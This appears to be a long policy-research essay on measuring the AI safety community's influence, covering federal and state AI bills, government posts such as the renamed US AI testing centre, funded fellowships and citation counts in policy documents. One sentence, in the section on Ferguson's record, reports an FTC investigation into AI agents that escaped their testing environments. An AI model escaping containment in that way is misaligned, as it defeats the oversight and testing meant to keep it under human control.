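| No override of stronger state laws | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1½** | **½** | **1 to 2** |

The state laws and the House draft make companies write safety frameworks but let each company choose its own risk thresholds, so they don't meet the demand for government standards. The Senate's proposed duty of care and power to block releases would meet it, if they survived the negotiations. On audits, Illinois gets half a point because no other state has its rule and the audits check a company against its own plan. The House draft also gets half a point, assuming its audits would work similarly.

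By this count, the House draft would leave the groups worse off than no law at all, even though it would apply nationwide rules that they had spent years promoting in the states. Their behaviour fits the score. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it because it would override state laws. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding those laws a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. The Senate draft could have scored better or worse than no law, depending on who would do the testing.

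Giving national coverage more weight than the states' freedom to experiment could reverse these results. If government standards counted for three points and the other demands for one each, doing nothing would still score 1½ and the House draft ½, but the Senate draft would score between 3 and 4. The weights matter a lot because each draft trades one demand against another, and the 20 signatories probably don't all have the same priorities.

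The letter itself came too late to have shaped either draft. The House members had published theirs three months earlier, and Reuters had already reported the Senate terms on 11 September. The signatories may have influenced both drafts through earlier meetings, but a researcher would need evidence of those meetings. The letter would be more useful for measuring later changes, because it records what the groups wanted on a known date. If a later Senate text let states pass stronger laws, for example, a researcher could use the letter to show that these groups had asked for exactly that.

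Even then, the AI safety community would have to share the credit. Seven of the 20 organisations are safety groups by the definition used here: the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, FAR.AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Secure AI Project. Most of the others, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, work on consumer protection, democracy, children or the power of technology companies. A senator might have accepted the demand for audits because a trusted consumer group supported it. Giving the community seven-twentieths of the credit would be arbitrary, because signing a letter takes far less work than drafting one and organising the coalition behind it.

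In September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators in the talks disagreed about how far to go, although their bill remained the most likely route to a federal law that year. On 1 December the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, was still complaining about conflicting state laws and asking for a consistent national approach.

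### Provisions enacted, and their share of AI law

The community's absolute record has improved quickly. At the end of 2024, none of SB 1047's eight provisions was law in any of the three states. Counting a provision once for each state that adopted it, and using the RAISE Act's final text, SB 53 and the RAISE Act added five and Illinois added four, for a total of nine by July 2026. Counting each kind of provision only once gives three at the end of 2025 and four in July 2026. The second count is a better measure of new rules, because a company that already publishes a safety framework for California has little extra to do when Illinois requires one.

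SB 53 and the RAISE Act made up less than 2% of the state AI laws adopted in 2025. Both came in the second half of the year, and 38 states had already adopted more than 100 AI laws in the first half, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported by Built In. In California, SB 53 was one of 24 AI-related laws enacted in the 2024 and 2025 sessions, or about 4%, by FREOPP's count.

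Nobody seems to have counted the provisions in all these laws, so estimating the community's share of them requires some guesswork. Suppose states passed 100 AI laws in 2025, each with four main provisions.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Community-backed provisions enacted that year | 5 | 4 |
| Running total | 5 | 9 |
| Share of the year's provisions if states pass 100 laws in both years | 1.3% | 1.0% |
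| Share of the year's provisions if states pass 150 laws in 2026 | 1.3% | 0.7% |

Either way, the share falls while the running total nearly doubles. The total number of laws has probably grown, though the evidence is only indirect. By March 2026, lawmakers in 45 states had introduced 1,561 AI bills, more than in all of 2024. Many deal with subjects far from catastrophic risk. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) lists chatbots, children's safety, watermarks and digital copies of real people among the year's main topics. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes legislators turning to narrower bills after governors rejected broader ones, including some that would have held developers responsible for biased systems.

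A falling share of this kind is a weak warning sign. Most AI laws, such as those against faked images of political candidates, don't prevent a legislature from requiring safety frameworks, so by the earlier test they don't belong in the denominator. They compete with safety bills mainly for hearing time and staff attention. About 30% of the bills in the ACLU and Brown sample would only have set up task forces, and such bills take up little of either.

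Counting only state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models gives the opposite result. AEI's October report identifies three states with such laws. Safety groups sponsored California's, and the other two follow the same pattern, so the community's share of these laws could be as high as 100%. But the share would stay at 100% even if every new law were weaker than the last, because no other movement was writing laws on the subject. The proportion of SB 1047's provisions that each state enacted is more informative. It was three-eighths in California, a quarter in New York and a half in Illinois, which makes Illinois the community's best result so far.

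A federal law could change all of these counts. If Congress passed the House draft, national rules would replace the three states' frontier laws. The count would fall from nine provisions to perhaps three or four, each applying nationwide. The change would be smaller for the companies, because the few developers large enough to face the strictest duties must already comply with California's law and will soon have to comply with New York's and Illinois's.

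## What do government positions show?

A law that requires AI companies to publish safety frameworks does little unless someone in government reads the frameworks and acts on them. Several organisations in and around the AI safety community train people for government jobs like this, and some pay their salaries while they work there. Counting these jobs can mislead, because a few carry real authority, most carry very little, and some people lose them within weeks.

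### Counting and weighting posts

The count should start from a list of posts, not a list of people. A researcher who looks for community members in government will find some, but will have nothing to divide the number by. An American list might run from the secretary of commerce and the president's science adviser down to the aides who brief individual members of Congress. Each post then needs a score p for its power, the fraction of the year t that its holder served, and the probability m that the holder belongs to the community. Summed over every post on the list,

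weighted share = Σ(p × t × m) / Σ(p × t).

Power here means what an official can do without anyone else's agreement. An official who can block a product or spend a budget should score far higher than one who can only write memos.

Suppose a country has 40 AI posts with a combined power of 200. In the first year, community members hold the directorship of a testing agency, with a power of 40, and three junior advisory jobs, with a power of 2 each. In the second year, the government creates ten more junior jobs, and the community has nine advisers. A different member becomes director but loses the job after a week, and an outsider serves the other 51 weeks.

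| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts held by members at any time | 4 of 40 | 10 of 50 |
| Share of posts | 10% | 20% |
| Weight of the directorship | 40 | 0.8 |
| Weight of the junior advisers | 6 | 18 |
| Weighted share | 46 of 200 (23%) | 18.8 of 220 (8.5%) |

The community's share of posts doubles, but its weighted share falls by almost two-thirds. However, its total weight would rise if a junior adviser's power were rated above about 6.5, or a sixth of the director's. Someone who has watched aides write most of a bill might well choose a figure that high, so a published count should include results under several sets of weights.

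### Routes into government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known fellowship for people entering AI policy in Washington. The fellowship places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. More than 80 fellows have received full-time placements since 2022, according to Horizon's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026) puts the 2025 cohort at 27, the largest up to then. It also gives a total of 150 people placed, but that may include Horizon's other programmes, so Horizon's own figure is safer for the fellowship.

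Not all of these fellows worked in government. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists two think tanks, the Carnegie Endowment and the Foundation for American Innovation, among the past hosts, along with the Commerce and State Departments and the Senate Commerce Committee.

Other programmes mainly train people. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had a record 74 people in its three-month fellowship in 2025, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). That year, alumni of its programmes went to the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, but also to Google DeepMind. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had 29 policy fellows in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki (2026).

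The 2025 total across the three programmes, 130 people, means little. GovAI's 74 three-month places amount to 18.5 years of full-time work, while Horizon's 27 places could amount to as much as 54 years. GovAI's fellows spend their three months in training, so the formula above counts them as zero until a government hires them. The total would also double-count anyone who goes from GovAI's programme to Horizon's.

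Governments' own AI safety bodies employ more people. McAleese counted 136 FTEs there in 2025, of which 85 were governance staff. Of the British, American and European bodies, only the European one can enforce binding rules, so a post in Brussels should usually get a higher p than an equally senior one in London or Washington. Some staff should also get an m below 1, because a career civil servant who transferred from another department may do excellent work on AI testing without having catastrophic risk as a main aim.

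### What happened to the American institute

In April 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute, where his job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models. Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who had founded the Alignment Research Center, was clearly a member of the AI safety community, and the institute was created to address the community's main concern. But the institute could not compel companies to submit models, so even then the post deserved only moderate weight in a measure of the community's leverage.

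The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes the change as a shift in emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. A job like Christiano's would have given its holder less influence at the renamed body, even with the same title and duties.

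The directorship then changed hands quickly. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became director in April 2026 and left in less than a week (24matins, *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va*, 2026). According to Сизов's *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (2026), the Washington Post's sources said that officials pushed Burns out because of his Anthropic connection, at a time when the administration was fighting the company. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, took over and resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

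Burns, a former Anthropic employee, ran the government's AI testing body in April, for less than 2% of the year. A census of government positions taken during that week would have counted Burns as the body's head without showing how briefly Burns held the post.

By November the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and still had no permanent head. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the centre had stopped publishing its research and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. If they are right, jobs at the centre could become more influential even though staff would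 have less independence.

The centre's experience also shows that an official can have access without influence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, to which the centre belongs, issued an export-control directive that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the market. The department lifted it by the end of the month, after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans. The centre was not central to that dispute, according to Сизов. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate how cybersecurity flaws are handled, and did not name the centre among the federal bodies taking part. A safety researcher at the centre would therefore have worked in the relevant department but perhaps had no say in either decision.

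A law could make the centre harder to bypass or rename. In June a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill might help the community more than another placement would, because it would make every post at the centre more valuable.

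### Who holds the main American posts

In October 2026 President Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton leads it with three other officials, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The table adds two officials outside the task force whose jobs directly concern AI.

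| Official | Post in late 2026 | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence; leads the task force | Chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission; federal prosecutor |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); task force | Solicitor general of Virginia |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon's chief technology officer; task force | Executive at Uber |
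| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management; task force | Managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz |
| Michael Kratsios | President's science adviser | Managing director at Scale AI |
| Arvind Raman | Director of NIST; acting head of the testing centre | Engineering dean at Purdue University |

None of the six came from a safety organisation, and three came from technology companies or their investors. Kupor's former firm belongs to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, two of Leading the Future's largest donors. David Sacks, the White House's AI and cryptocurrency "czar" until March, was also a venture capitalist.

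Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority or budget. Most of its members' formal power comes from their other jobs. For example, Ferguson can investigate companies, and Kupor oversees federal hiring rules. But the task force reports directly to the president and may still settle disputes between departments, so a weight based only on legal powers would be too low.

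The administration's stated position is mostly against new rules. Trump has largely dismissed technology leaders' warnings about AI, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), and in September asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary accord. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Clayton's task force is concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026). This approach allows for enforcement, but not for the government safety standards that the coalition letter demanded.

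Ferguson's record shows that a count of the community's members in government can miss relevant actions by other officials. The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. Ferguson has no known ties to the community, so membership would not predict that he would use legal powers to investigate one of its main worries, agents that escape human control, or that he would also investigate one of its own organisations.

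### How industry gains influence

Senior appointments are only one way for companies to shape policy, and perhaps not the most important. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI policy experts about regulatory capture. They define capture as an outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, a company that persuades a government to adopt a rule that serves the public interest has not captured it.

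The study covered 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The experts came from government, academia and civil society, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed them a table of possible mechanisms and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

| Mechanism | Interviews that named it |
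|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as framing regulation as a threat to the race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture, such as funding university laboratories | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding details about models | 9 |
| Status, such as officials' deference to famous executives | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Experts disagreed about the "revolving door", the movement of staff between government and industry. Some called it pervasive in Congress, while others thought it would become a serious problem only once governments had AI rules to enforce. Most of the study's examples concern people leaving government. A top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Cédric O, a former senior French official,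 co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the European Union's AI Act.

A count of government posts would show these moves only as vacancies. A fairer comparison of the two sides would record where people go as well as where they come from. It might show that a safety organisation loses influence when its best-placed contact in a committee takes a job at an AI company, even though the organisation's headcount hasn't changed.

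The interview counts measure how many experts raised a mechanism, not how much that mechanism changed policy. The table of options may have prompted answers the experts would not have given unaided. The interviews also predate the second Trump administration, which put several people from the technology industry into senior posts, so the experts' split over the revolving door may be out of date. Most experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence it had.

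### Are funded placements a form of capture?

Philanthropists also pay for people to work in government. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million in seed funding, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics argued that a single donor was steering lawmakers towards speculative catastrophes rather than harms that AI was already causing, and towards licensing rules that might protect the leading companies.

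Wei and colleagues limit their definition of capture to industry, but several of the mechanisms they describe apply equally to a foundation. They describe companies paying for government roles that have no public funding, and officials adopting the views of people in their social networks. If a donor funds only fellows who already worry about catastrophic risk, staff in the offices that host them will hear more about that risk than about biased hiring software, even if nobody gives the fellows instructions. A fellow may also hope for a later job at an organisation the same donor supports.

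Judging whether the outcome goes against the public interest is harder. A foundation doesn't profit when a safety law passes, whereas a company does profit when it writes its own exemption. This important difference would shrink if money from Anthropic's founders began to pay for congressional aides. A fellow could then advise on a bill that affected the fortune that paid their salary, and the placement would look much like the industry-funded ones that worried Wei and colleagues' experts.

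Defenders of the fellowships reply that governments badly need the help. GovAI's report describes expertise and staffing inside government bodies as "normally uncomfortably scarce", though GovAI trains people for such jobs and so has an interest in saying this. Wei and colleagues, who are not defending any fellowship, also recommend building technical capacity in government, because officials without it have to rely on companies for information. Fellows' pay gives some idea of how limited government resources are. Binghamton University lists a $130,000 salary for a mid-level Horizon fellow, plus $20,000 a year in stipends. A cohort of 27 at that rate would cost about $4 million a year, two-fifths of the $10 million that the US government allocates to its AI testing centre.

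Technical staff don't always push for stricter rules. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that more technical expertise in congressional offices made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. So a fellow might weaken a safety bill by explaining that part of it wouldn't work, but the community might still be better off with a bill that works.

The scarcity argument justifies paying for experts, but not letting one group of donors choose them. A public fund, or a pool of donors with different priorities, could pay for the same posts. Until one exists, offices could disclose who pays each fellow and keep fellows away from decisions that affect their funders. Wei and colleagues report that conflict-of-interest reviews are less rigorous for AI than for older fields, partly because ethics offices don't know the industry well.

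The counterfactual problem also applies to counts of government posts, because a fellow adds one to the count regardless of what the host office would have done otherwise. If the office would have hired its own AI specialist, the fellowship changed who did the job and perhaps what advice the office got. If it would have had nobody, the fellow may have put AI on its agenda.

### Deciding who is a member

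Records of who trained or paid someone are the easiest evidence to find, but they are weak evidence of what that person believes. Horizon places fellows who work on biotechnology as well as AI, and some of its AI fellows may care mainly about competition with China. A researcher could still code them all as members of the AI safety community, because the effective altruism movement's website lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "AI safety & policy", along with information security and biosecurity. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* include a Marine Corps pilot who works on the safe adoption of autonomous aircraft and a professor of public administration. Both might be members of the community, but the fellowship alone doesn't establish that.

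*Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, a project to chart everyone who could shape American AI policy, says that no public resource shows where these people and groups stand on the main questions. Its list separates "AI safety & alignment" groups such as Redwood Research from "think tanks & policy orgs", which include GovAI, IAPS and the Secure AI Project. Using the first label alone to identify the AI safety community would exclude much of its policy staff.

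Better evidence includes what someone has written or said about catastrophic risk, which jobs they have chosen over several years, and whether they describe themselves as part of the community. Two coders could independently judge each person using the same evidence and report how often they disagreed. They should apply the same standard to people from industry, since a former venture capitalist may disagree with their old firm just as a former Horizon fellow may disagree with Horizon's donors.

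Publishing the names of suspected safety advocates would make it easier to dismiss them. If the reports about Burns are accurate, Burns lost a senior post just for having worked at one AI company. Researchers could publish only totals and coding rules, but then others couldn't check their judgements. Officials who fear dismissal also have good reason to play down their connections, so if the number of identifiable community members in the US government falls after 2025, part of the fall could be due to people not disclosing their ties.

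## What do citations in government documents show?

An official who plays down ties to the AI safety community may still cite its work, and researchers can count those citations without guessing what the official believes. They can also divide that count by the total number of citations to get the community's share. But both numbers depend heavily on which documents a database collects and which references its software recognises.

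### How Overton finds citations

The largest such database is Overton, launched in 2019, which indexes documents written mainly for or by policymakers. Its software crawls the public websites of selected governments, intergovernmental organisations (such as the World Bank), think tanks and charities, and collects their reports, white papers, parliamentary transcripts and other documents.

Policy documents often have no bibliography, so Overton's software has to look for references throughout the text. According to Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?*, the software splits each document into chunks, usually paragraphs, and scores each chunk for signs of a reference, such as italics, authors' names or "et al." If the score is high enough, it tries to pick out the title, year and source. It then searches for them in Crossref, a register of scholarly publications,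 and among Overton's own documents. It accepts only results that are similar enough to the original chunk.

Overton sets these thresholds strictly, because it would rather miss a reference than record a wrong one. It aims to find at least 80% of scholarly references and to have at least 98% of its scholarly matches be correct. For most English-language sources that cite journal articles, Overton says it finds at least 95% of the references.

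### What the index covers

Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined the 17.5 million policy documents in Overton's index in June 2025. Only 7.7% had a detectable reference to scholarly work, and 10.6% had one to another policy document. Government documents made up 85.7% of the index, but only 4.7% of them cited scholarly work, compared with 20.9% of documents from intergovernmental organisations and 31.0% of those from think tanks.

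These differences can create false trends. At the rates above, about 11% of documents would cite scholarly work in an index with 70% government documents and 15% from each of the other two sources. If Overton then added government documents until it reached its present mix, that share would fall below 8% even if no organisation changed how often it cited scholarly work. Murat and colleagues found that newer documents cite scholarly work less often, and they think the growing proportion of government documents may be part of the reason. References to other policy documents are more common in recent years, partly because Overton can match only documents it has already indexed.

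Raw counts are even less reliable for comparisons over time. *Overton* (Szomszor and Adie, 2022) analysed a version of the index with 4.5 million documents, so the index nearly quadrupled in a few years. A safety group's citation count could have risen substantially over that period just because Overton indexed more documents.

Comparisons between countries have similar problems. American documents make up 40% of the index, and 5.0% of them cite scholarly work. Japan has the third-largest national collection, after the United States and Spain, but its documents contain few detectable references. Japanese officials may cite less research, but the software also works best on Western reference styles and has trouble detecting local literature that Crossref doesn't list.

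### Which sources governments cite

*Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources* (Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger, 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour*) uses Overton to examine whose work governments cite. It covers 1.2 million government documents from 2000 to 2024, each with at least one reference. Of the policy sources cited, 80% came from government agencies, 11% from intergovernmental organisations, and 9% from think tanks and other organisations. Of the documents, 52% cited only policy sources, 24% only scholarly ones, and 24% both.

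Scholarly works received 8.7 million citations, about three times as many as policy sources. If think tanks and similar bodies received 9% of the policy citations, they received about 2% of all citations. A community that publishes largely through think tanks is therefore competing for a small share of government citations, at least across all subjects. AI may be different, because until recently governments had written little about advanced AI and so had fewer of their own documents to cite.

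The study's model estimates that 53% of government documents on technology cite at least one scholarly source, but the papers they cite tend to be well known already. The median one had 13 times as many academic citations as comparable papers. The cited papers are also old, averaging about ten years in Szomszor and Adie's data. Much of the research on advanced AI is too new to have built up that kind of record, so a low citation count today may reflect the field's age more than its standing with officials.

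Many safety researchers also publish preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on alignment safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system's goals and behaviour are safe enough for it to be used. None of the listed work had been formally peer reviewed. Overton probably misses many citations to papers like these, because it can only match papers that are in Crossref or that it has indexed as policy documents. The preprint server arXiv, which AI researchers use heavily, registers its papers with a different agency, DataCite. The preprint by Murat and colleagues is registered this way. Overton might still count a citation to it, because the same paper later appeared in a journal, but many safety papers never do.

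Unmatched preprints could have a large effect on the safety community's measured share of citations. Suppose a government report cites 100 works, of which 10 are by safety organisations. If 6 of those 10 are preprints that Overton can't match, but only 10 of the other 90 are, Overton will match 84 works, of which 4 are by safety organisations. The community's share will appear to be 4.8% instead of 10%.

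Ideas can also reach governments second-hand. If the UK AI Security Institute adopts a test that a safety laboratory invented, and the Canadian government then cites the institute, the laboratory gets no citation. This could happen often, because most of the policy sources that governments cite are official documents. Foreign governments cite the US and British governments far more than any other national government, more than 10,000 times each in Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger's data. A small community that persuades officials in London or Washington may therefore have more influence than its own citations suggest.

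### Citations along party lines

American think tanks look much more important in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026), a working paper from Northwestern University. It covers about 2 million US policy documents from 1998 to September 2021, written by 231 think tanks and 105 government organisations. When government bodies cited a policy document that cited scientific research, the document came from a think tank more often than from another government body or an intergovernmental organisation. Think tanks supplied close to 58% of such documents cited in Congress. When the cited document did not cite scientific research, other government bodies were the main source.

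This is compatible with the 9% figure, which covers all the policy sources that 185 countries' governments cited, whether or not those sources used science. A safety group that bases its reports on published research may therefore do better in Congress than the worldwide average suggests. However, the definition of a think tank is broad, and the 231 include the consulting firms Accenture and Boston Consulting Group, as well as two safety community organisations, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy.

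Kim and colleagues also found that congressional committees cite think tanks along party lines, most clearly in the House. When Democrats controlled the House, a committee document's odds of citing a left-leaning think tank were about 50% higher than under Republicans, and its odds of citing a right-leaning one were about 20% lower. Senate committees also cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democrats, but showed no clear difference for right-leaning ones.

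Think tanks divide in a similar way. Those on the left cited one another roughly ten times as often as they cited the right, while those on the right cited one another more than twice as often as they cited the left. The overall division grew over two decades, mainly because left-leaning think tanks became more insular. It was weaker among documents that cited science, especially highly cited science, mostly because both sides cited non-ideological organisations such as RAND more often, not each other. The study can't establish that science reduced the division, since less partisan topics may attract more research.

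Kim and colleagues class both safety organisations as non-ideological, which might help them get cited whichever party is in power. But the data end before the large AI super PACs existed, and a group that now seems close to one party could lose that advantage. If the House pattern holds for AI, a new majority could change which groups committees cite even if every group keeps publishing the same kind of work. A jump in citations after a change of party control is therefore not good evidence that the community's influence has grown.

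### A citation share

A usable measure of relative leverage needs a fixed list of safety organisations and a clear rule for what counts as an AI policy document. For each issuing body and year,

citation share = citations to listed safety organisations / all citations in AI policy documents.

The researcher should draw up the list of organisations before counting citations, to avoid adding a group because it was cited. A fixed list will miss organisations founded later, so the share may fall because the list is out of date. Publishing a second series with a list updated every year would show how much this matters. The narrow and wide counts need separate lists, since papers from Anthropic's safety staff belong only in the wide count.

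It is important to keep the issuing bodies apart. In this invented example, the community's share rises at both bodies but falls when the researcher combines them:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary research office | 2 of 100 (2%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Expert panel | 90 of 900 (10%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
| Both | 92 of 1,000 (9.2%) | 150 of 2,000 (7.5%) |

The combined share falls because the research office, which cites the community less, published far more in the second year. The community's total rises from 92 citations to 150.

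One long report can also dominate the citation count. In Szomszor and Adie's data, 4.4% of files contained 89% of the scholarly references. A second figure, the percentage of documents that cite at least one listed organisation, would give a short ministerial paper the same weight as a long scientific review.

Government documents will usually cite any one group only a few times. Overton's *Which think tanks are cited most often by the UK Government?* found that the most cited think tank, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, appeared in 157 government documents between 2015 and 2021, or about 22 a year. The think tank in tenth place appeared in fewer than nine a year. If a safety group's count doubled from two documents to four, the increase could easily be chance.

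An organisation can also track an absolute measure, the percentage of its papers that at least one policy document cites. Overton's *Benchmarking %age cited in policy* gives about 5% as a very general rule, but the figure can exceed 60% in public health and be as low as 0.1% in quantum physics. The figure also depends on the database. A study which used Altmetric instead found policy citations for only 1.12% of papers from 2012 to 2018. A safety group should therefore compare its percentage with that of papers of similar age and subject in the same database.

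### Trying it on two AI reports

Two prominent documents show the practical difficulties. The UK Government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on capabilities and risks, in October 2023, just before the AI Safety Summit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), a scientific review by Yoshua Bengio and 91 co-authors, has 1,451 references, according to a briefing of the same name from BISI, a British institute.

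The 2026 report has 1,451 references, so each percentage point of citation share represents about 15 of them. At five minutes per reference, finding out who wrote them all would take about 120 hours, while a random sample of 200 would take about 17 hours. If the sample gave a share of 10%, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 10% from 20% but not from 12%.

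Researchers also need a rule for counting citations to joint work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* lists one paper on safety cases under both Redwood Research and the British government's AI Security Institute. A researcher could give Redwood half a citation for it. The institute also provides the 2026 report's secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. Researchers should count the report's citations to the institute's work separately, because they are less independent than citations from a ministry with no connection to the institute.

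A change in the community's share between 2023 and 2026 would be hard to interpret even with perfect counts. The British government published the 2023 paper itself. It also commissioned the 2026 report, but independent experts had full discretion over the content. The share could be higher in 2026 because scientists cite more safety research than civil servants do. Comparing successive editions of the international report would avoid this problem. The 2023 paper's web page changed in April 2025, so anyone counting its references should use an archived copy from 2023.

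Neither document sets policy. The 2023 paper states that it doesn't represent the government's position, and a high share of citations in either would mainly show that the community's research was prominent in expert discussion. A citation count would also miss any changes the drafters made to the 2023 paper in response to comments from its panel. Bengio and Paul Christiano, who later joined the US AI Safety Institute, were both on that panel.

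### What a citation is for

Overton counts citations equally even when documents use the cited work very differently. A regulator might cite a safety laboratory's experiment as its reason for requiring a test. A ministry might cite it in an introduction that says AI carries risks, then propose nothing about them. A third document might cite it only to explain why the government disagrees. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger say their citation data don't measure the direct impact of evidence on policy.

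Sorting citations by purpose can change the result. Suppose that a government's AI documents contain 100 citations in one year:

| Purpose of the citation | All citations | To safety organisations | Community's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a reason for a decision | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Provides background or decoration | 70 | 5 | 7% |
| Presents a view that the document rejects | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| **Total** | **100** | **10** | **10%** |

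The community has 10% of all citations but only 5% of those that support a decision. Officials rarely answer a group that nobody listens to, so even citations in which they reject the community's views are evidence of its prominence, though not of agreement.

Two people could sort real citations by independently reading each passage and asking whether the decision would lose one of its stated reasons without the cited work. Overton's software can retrieve some of these passages, but it leaves out ambiguous matches and documents that mark their references with bare numbers in the text. Those documents need to be checked by hand.

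Readers can't always tell from a citation whether the evidence came before the decision, because officials sometimes choose a policy and then look for research to justify it. Comparing drafts can help. If a testing rule appears in a consultation draft without the citation and in the final version with it, the cited work probably didn't prompt the rule. If the rule and the citation first appear in the same draft, the work may have mattered, though officials might have adopted the rule without it.

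A single citation can also matter more than dozens of others. In its ranking of the think tanks that the British government cites, Overton notes that one organisation may want a government to adopt a whole recommendation in one document, while another may prefer many small mentions that mark it as an expert.

### Security policy and other closed processes

Defence accounted for less than 1% of the documents in Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger's study, while health and the environment together made up about 38%. The defence figure understates how much governments work on defence, because they publish less of that work and Overton can index only public documents. Overton warns that its rankings may underrate think tanks that work on closed subjects such as defence, and that private meetings often leave no trace in policy documents.

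Much of AI policy touches on these closed subjects, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and military uses of AI. The 2023 British paper drew partly on intelligence assessments, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Outsiders can't check whether those assessments relied on work by safety researchers. A safety group, or a company that sells AI systems to a security agency, could brief the agency every month without appearing in a public reference list.

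Greater government secrecy can also look like a change in the community's influence. Suppose public AI documents contain 100 citations, 10 of them to safety organisations. If a testing agency that supplied 40 of the citations, including 8 of those 10, stops publishing, the community's share drops from 10% to 3.3% (2 of 60), even if the agency's staff keep reading the same research. The American testing centre's move from published research to informal reports for the White House could have this effect.

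Comparing only bodies that published in both years would remove the false drop. In the example, the share at the remaining bodies is 3.3% in both years. But that comparison leaves out the agency that used the community's work most, so a researcher would have to interview current or former staff to learn whether the agency still uses it.
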